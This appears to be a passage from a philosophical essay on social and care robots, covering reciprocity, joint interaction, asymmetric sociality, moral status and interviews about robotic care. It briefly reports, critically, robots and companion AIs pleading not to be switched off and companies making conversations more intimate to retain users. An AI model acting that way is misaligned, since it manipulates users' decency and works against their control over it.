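A user may have a complaint even if she has no false belief about the robot. Jessica Heesen, who leads a research group on media ethics and the philosophy of technology in Tübingen, makes such an argument in *Considerations on AI-imitations of Humans from an Ethical Perspective* (Blog of the APA, 2025). Heesen writes about chatbots, artificial companions and avatars, but her argument applies equally to talking robots.

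People who talk to each other normally expect reciprocity and an interest in mutual understanding. They also expect each other to be truthful, which means not just pretending or using the conversation for some other purpose. According to Heesen, AI that imitates humans raises these expectations but cannot meet them, because it has no inner life and only calculates the most probable answer. Most of the companies behind artificial companions want to prolong conversations so they can learn more about the user, and one way to do this is to make the conversations more emotional and intimate. *The Ethics of Humanlikeness in AI Therapy Chatbots* makes a similar point about mental health care, where chatbots simulate therapeutic relationships but can't fulfil the ethical requirements that come with them.

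Human conversation often falls short of this ideal too, as Heesen admits. A receptionist who says "lovely to see you" may not mean it, and nobody feels cheated. The argument is more convincing for remarks that people don't treat as mere politeness. Heesen gives the example of an artificial friend that says it will be sad if its user switches it off. Nao's scripted plea in 2018 was similar. A company that uses such a plea to keep its customers is taking advantage of their decency, which is objectionable even if they know they are talking to a machine.

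Heesen's main remedy is labelling, so that people know when they are dealing with AI. This would help someone who mistakes a chatbot for a person, but it would have done little for the students in the switch-off experiment, who could see that Nao was a robot, and it won't help a resident who forgets the label. Heesen also wants people to treat artificial companions as media that humans create for specific purposes, and to examine them as critically as a newspaper or a television channel. A care home could start by finding out who receives the recordings of what its residents tell the robot.

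## What kind of relationship a person can have with a robot

A care home resident can tell her robot about her late husband every evening for a year and become very fond of it. Nobody doubts that she then has some kind of relationship with the robot, but people disagree about whether the robot also has one with her.

The abstract of "Imitating the Human" on PhilArchive covers the design of social robots, including the aim of establishing intimate relationships, and their use, for example in elderly care. It also makes conceptual claims about reciprocity and our understanding of social interaction. In the new interactions that the paper's subtitle refers to, a machine takes a role that people thought only another person could fill. If people are right about what reciprocity requires, these interactions lack it.

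According to PhilArchive's list of its references, the paper cites *What is a Human?* (2007), in which Peter Kahn and colleagues consider nine psychological benchmarks for humanlike robots. They list reciprocity separately from "authenticity of relation", and they want benchmarks that researchers can test. A robot that plays draughts with the resident responds to every move she makes. A psychologist could measure how well it adapts to her, but would find it much harder to measure whether the game means anything to the robot.

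The abstract contains claims about design, use and concepts, but none about how a care home should treat a robot or what to expect of one. Schleidgen and Friedrich draw conclusions of that kind in their paper on joint interaction.

### Doing something together

Suppose the resident and the robot lay a table together. She puts down the plates, it brings the cutlery, and each waits when the other is in the way. Schleidgen and Friedrich start from a common definition of joint action, in which two or more individuals coordinate what they do in space and time to change their environment. Laying the table in this way seems to meet that definition.

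Between humans, though, joint action also depends on sharing representations, predicting what the other will do, and accounting for the effects of both partners' actions. Most researchers agree that this requires mutual understanding, at least about what matters for the task. Schleidgen and Friedrich prefer the term "joint interaction", because mutual understanding depends on interaction. They therefore need to find out whether the resident and the robot understand each other.

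Schleidgen and Friedrich think people project their own attitudes and abilities onto robots. If the resident is doing this, any confidence she has that she understands the robot is little evidence about the robot and no evidence about whether it understands her. They examine several accounts of understanding to see whether any would apply to both the person and the robot.

In Claude Shannon's mathematical theory, communication succeeds when the receiver reproduces the message the sender selected. If the resident asks for the blue plates and the robot's transcript contains exactly her words, the communication has succeeded. Shannon left out meaning on purpose, because it depends on the people involved and he wanted to measure information. Robots and telephone lines both meet this standard easily. Schleidgen and Friedrich reject the theory as an account of understanding because it reduces communication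 to information processing.

Phenomenologists, who study experience as people live through it, offer a different account. Emmanuel Levinas held that another person always remains partly beyond our understanding, and that this is why we need to communicate at all. Critics who follow Levinas say that humanlike robots only invite people to talk to copies of themselves. Schleidgen and Friedrich think this tradition may call for a completely new account of communication with robots, which nobody has yet worked out. Levinas also seems a poor guide to what is special about robots, because if nobody fully understands anybody else, incomplete understanding can't distinguish the robot from the resident's daughter.

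Theories of mindreading deal with how people work out what others think, want and feel. According to theory-theory, they use an unspoken theory of how minds work to infer, for instance, that someone who keeps glancing at the door is probably expecting a visitor. According to simulation theory, they imagine themselves in the other person's position and notice what they would think or feel. Schleidgen and Friedrich argue that a robot would need a wide range of mental states, including desires and emotions, as well as a psychological theory or the ability to simulate.

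They describe this as an engineering challenge and don't claim it is impossible. Since 2022, theory-theory has looked like the easier standard for a machine, because large language models can often identify what a person in a given situation believes or wants. Simulation is harder, because a robot that has never missed anyone has no experience of its own to draw on when the resident misses her husband.

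Shaun Gallagher, an interactionist, thinks that people often don't need to work out what others think or feel. They can see that someone is annoyed from the way she puts down a plate, and can hear what she thinks as she says it. Gallagher holds that thinking takes place partly in speech, gestures and facial expressions, whose meaning depends on the social situation. A robot could take part only if it had a body and engaged with its surroundings in the same sense humans do. Schleidgen and Friedrich leave open whether engineers can build such a robot.

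Schleidgen and Friedrich conclude that it is not legitimate, "at least for the time being", to speak of joint interaction between humans and robots. The resident and the robot can still "cause events in the world together", such as the laying of the table. But they argue by elimination, so they must rule out every plausible account of joint interaction. They acknowledge that joint interaction with robots seems to work in some contexts, and that a less demanding concept could explain this. One candidate is Stephen Butterfill and Ian Apperly's "minimal theory of mind", which would require only simple forms of perceiving and believing. Another comes from Johanna Seibt.

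### Seibt's asymmetric sociality

Seibt uses the term "asymmetric sociality" for social interaction in which one side lacks the capacities of a full social agent. Robots can simulate social actions in various ways, so on Seibt's view an interaction with a robot can be more or less social.

Zebrowski and McGraw (2022), in *Carving Up Participation*, defend a related idea, which Seibt and colleagues call "sociomorphing". People who behave socially towards a robot may be perceiving its real capacities and adjusting to them, as they do with animals, rather than imagining that it has human ones. For example, people undress in front of a dog without feeling ashamed.

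Zebrowski has a dog that steals things and brings them into view so that someone will chase her. The angrier Zebrowski gets, the more the dog seems to enjoy it. Both of them keep the game going, though this doesn't show that the dog plans it as a human would. Their interaction is social but very unequal. Zebrowski and McGraw accept that people make most of the meaning in interactions with present robots, but they think this may soon change. *Are friends electric?* (Prescott and Robillard, 2020) also compares relationships with robots to relationships with animals, and recommends judging them by the relationship itself rather than by what a robot essentially is.

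Schleidgen and Friedrich reject asymmetric sociality on moral grounds. They argue that it would either lower established moral standards to fit what robots can do or create double standards for what counts as joint interaction. But this doesn't show that Seibt's description is wrong. If the resident's dealings with her robot are social in a lopsided way, they remain so even if that is bad for morality.

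The objection makes more sense as advice about how to talk about robots. Schleidgen and Friedrich ask when it is legitimate to "speak of" joint interaction, and they point out that the words people use for robots affect what people expect of robots. In *Soziale Roboter*, Armin Grunwald writes that people in industry speak of the "colleague robot" and of robots that cooperate with humans as equals. He argues that this language suggests that robots have the same moral and legal status as people. He also recounts how American soldiers in Iraq gave Boomer, a bomb-disposal robot, an improvised military funeral and two medals.

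However, "asymmetric" is an odd word to object to for this reason, since it makes clear that the two sides are not equals. Holding different partners to different standards isn't necessarily a double standard. Parents expect less of a toddler who helps to lay the table than of an adult, and this doesn't make them expect less of adults. Schleidgen and Friedrich would need evidence that people who think of robots as asymmetric partners go on to expect too much of robots or too little of each other.

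Seibt's approach also allows for differences that a yes-or-no answer leaves out. Bielefeld University's *How social should AI be* (2024), on a talk by Seibt, distinguishes several ways of sharing a workplace. Colleagues may work as a team, or do separate work while recognising each other as social agents. Someone can also work next to a thing merely by adapting to its movements. The resident might begin by steering her walking frame around the robot and a year later feel that she has company while she reads. On Schleidgen and Friedrich's view, there was no joint interaction at either time, which is probably true but leaves out the change in how she experiences the robot.

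In *Alienation and Recognition*, Bisconti and Carnevale (2022) write that scholars either deny that humans and robots can interact socially or accept an asymmetric sociality, and they want to replace this choice with a more holistic account of the interaction. The choice matters a lot to Schleidgen and Friedrich, because they reject both the minimal theory of mind and Seibt's proposal on the same moral grounds. Without those two rejections, their argument shows only that people and robots don't interact jointly in the full human sense, which Seibt can agree with.

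### Moral subjects and moral patients

Schleidgen and Friedrich also conclude that people are not entitled to have moral expectations of robots. Nor are people justified in treating robots as moral subjects or as moral patients, which are beings that can be owed duties for their own sake.

The conclusion about moral subjects is plausible. If a friend promises to visit the resident and doesn't come, the resident can ask why, and the friend can see that this hurt her and apologise. If the robot doesn't come, she can complain to the care home or the manufacturer. Blaming the robot would make sense only if it could understand what it had done, which is the sort of understanding that joint interaction requires.

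Being a moral patient doesn't require joint interaction. A newborn baby, a hen and a person in the last stage of dementia can't coordinate a plan with anyone, yet hurting any of them wrongs them. So the absence of joint interaction doesn't by itself show that robots are not moral patients.

Schleidgen and Friedrich could reply that the baby will learn to interact, but this doesn't cover the hen or the person with dementia. They could also say that babies and many animals already interact with people through looks, sounds and games, which fits Gallagher's account quite well. But a concept of interaction that includes the hen would be much less demanding than the one they apply to robots, and some robots might satisfy it. They would also be accepting the kind of unequal interaction they rejected when Seibt proposed it.

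A more modest reading avoids the counterexamples. Schleidgen and Friedrich say early in the paper that speaking of joint interaction may bear on whether people should treat robots as moral patients. If robots were real partners, that would be a reason to treat them well, but they aren't, so the reason doesn't apply. On this reading the inference is sound, but it removes only one argument for robots' moral status.

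There are other possible grounds for treating robots as moral patients. According to *Social Robots and Society*, some people look to a robot's properties, including ones it only imitates, and others to the relationships that people form with it. The most obvious relevant property is the ability to suffer. If that is what counts, the case against robots as moral patients rests on their lack of feeling, and joint interaction is irrelevant. If relationships count, the soldiers' attachment to Boomer might matter even though Boomer never understood them. The appeal to suffering seems more convincing, because it explains why a baby matters before anyone has formed a relationship with it. It also makes the moral status of robots depend on whether they can feel, and functionalists and Fuchs disagree about that.

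### Care without a human on the other side

Mihailov and Wangmo (2025) argue in *Does Humanness Matter?* that social robots can sometimes give better care than people because they lack human traits. On this view, the lack of reciprocity described so far need not always be a defect. Mihailov and Wangmo draw partly on interviews with 67 people in German-speaking Switzerland: 27 people aged 65 or over, 17 family caregivers and 23 professional caregivers. The interviews averaged 96 minutes and covered several technologies, including the robot Pepper. Such evidence had been scarce. A 2021 review, *Potentials and challenges of social robots in relationships with older people*, found that ethical assessments of social robots relied entirely on theory.

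Much of what the participants said supports Schleidgen and Friedrich. The participants found Pepper cold and unnatural and said it had no feelings. One professional caregiver said that responding to someone and validating her feelings already puts you in a relationship with her, and that "the machine will never be able to build a relationship". An older participant saw no need for a robot's advice to get moving.

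But some participants saw an advantage in receiving care from a robot instead of a human. One older woman said she would rather have a robot bathe her than the many different caregivers who saw her in such a vulnerable state. A family caregiver said that shame persists far into dementia, especially for men who have to be washed by women, and asked why Pepper shouldn't lather their backs.

Mihailov and Wangmo treat "human" as a dual character concept, one that both describes and sets a standard. "Father", for example, means a biological parent, but also someone who ought to give love and support. People who say that care needs a human touch are thinking of warmth and empathy, but humans also judge each other, lose patience and sometimes mock the people they look after. A robot won't think less of a resident who has soiled her clothes, and it won't get irritated when someone with dementia keeps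 asking the same question.

Mihailov and Wangmo also distinguish a reduction in human contact from emotional neglect. People need a certain amount of contact, and the children in Romanian orphanages under Ceaușescu, whom nobody played with or talked to, suffered terrible harm without it. But a reduction doesn't necessarily harm someone who has enough. This is a fair point, although they don't say how much is enough, and a care home with a tight budget may be tempted to set the figure low.

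The interviews are weak evidence that robots would do intimate tasks better. Pepper was not built to wash anyone, so participants had to imagine a robot that could. Another older participant took the opposite view and would let a robot bring food and tablets but not handle personal things. Very few participants said that a nice robot would be better than an unsympathetic caregiver, or that robotic care would be better than none. Mihailov and Wangmo themselves say that the findings don't generalise and that the wish to give acceptable answers would have influenced participants. The interviews do show why some people might prefer a robot.

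The woman who wanted a robot to bathe her expected to feel less ashamed. This fits the view that robots lack reciprocity, because people feel shame in front of someone whose opinion of them matters. People can undress in front of a dog for the same reason. Mihailov and Wangmo's claim is about the use of robots, and it is compatible with the conceptual claims of Seifert, Friedrich and Schleidgen.

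It also suggests that designing robots to seem human could spoil the advantage. Mihailov and Wangmo cite an experiment in which people told a faceless avatar more about a personal event than they told one that looked human. A bathing robot with a sympathetic face might bring back some of the embarrassment it was meant to prevent. A camera might do the same if residents thought staff could watch.

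The argument is less convincing for conversation. Mihailov and Wangmo write that artificial intelligence can make people feel heard, but Yidan Yin and colleagues, whose study they cite, also found that labelling a reply as coming from AI weakens this effect. Knowing that only a machine is in the room helps someone in the bath, but it may disappoint someone who is talking about her dead husband. Still, a robot can answer the same question again and again without losing patience, which is probably an advantage, particularly if the alternative is a tired nurse who avoids the conversation.

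Mihailov and Wangmo don't expect robots to replace caregivers on a large scale, because care consists of many connected tasks. They also cite research from Japan, where robots increased the need for human labour because nurses had to make sure the machines worked. They hope robots will relieve staff of some tasks and leave them more time for people. If a care home used the saved hours to cut staff instead, residents could have too little human contact, and Mihailov and Wangmo's own distinction would then give a reason against using the robot.

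### Citations of the paper

"Imitating the Human" seems to have attracted little discussion. In September 2025, PhilArchive listed one citation of it, without naming the citing work. It lists 23 citations for Damiano and Dumouchel's 2018 article on anthropomorphism and 127 for Robert and Linda Sparrow's 2006 article on robots in aged care. The comparison is rough, because both articles are older and such databases miss some citations.

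Several works on neighbouring subjects also don't cite the paper. Schleidgen and Friedrich don't cite it in their joint-interaction paper of October 2022, and Mihailov and Wangmo cite neither paper. In *ADMIRE*, Manzeschke and Assadi (2026) present a tool for uncovering the hidden assumptions about humans and machines that guide developers, and they discuss how technology changes people's relationship to themselves. They don't cite "Imitating the Human" either, even though its concern is very close to theirs and Manzeschke and another co-author, Jochen Steil, took part in the Hagen chair's 2022 event on care robotics.
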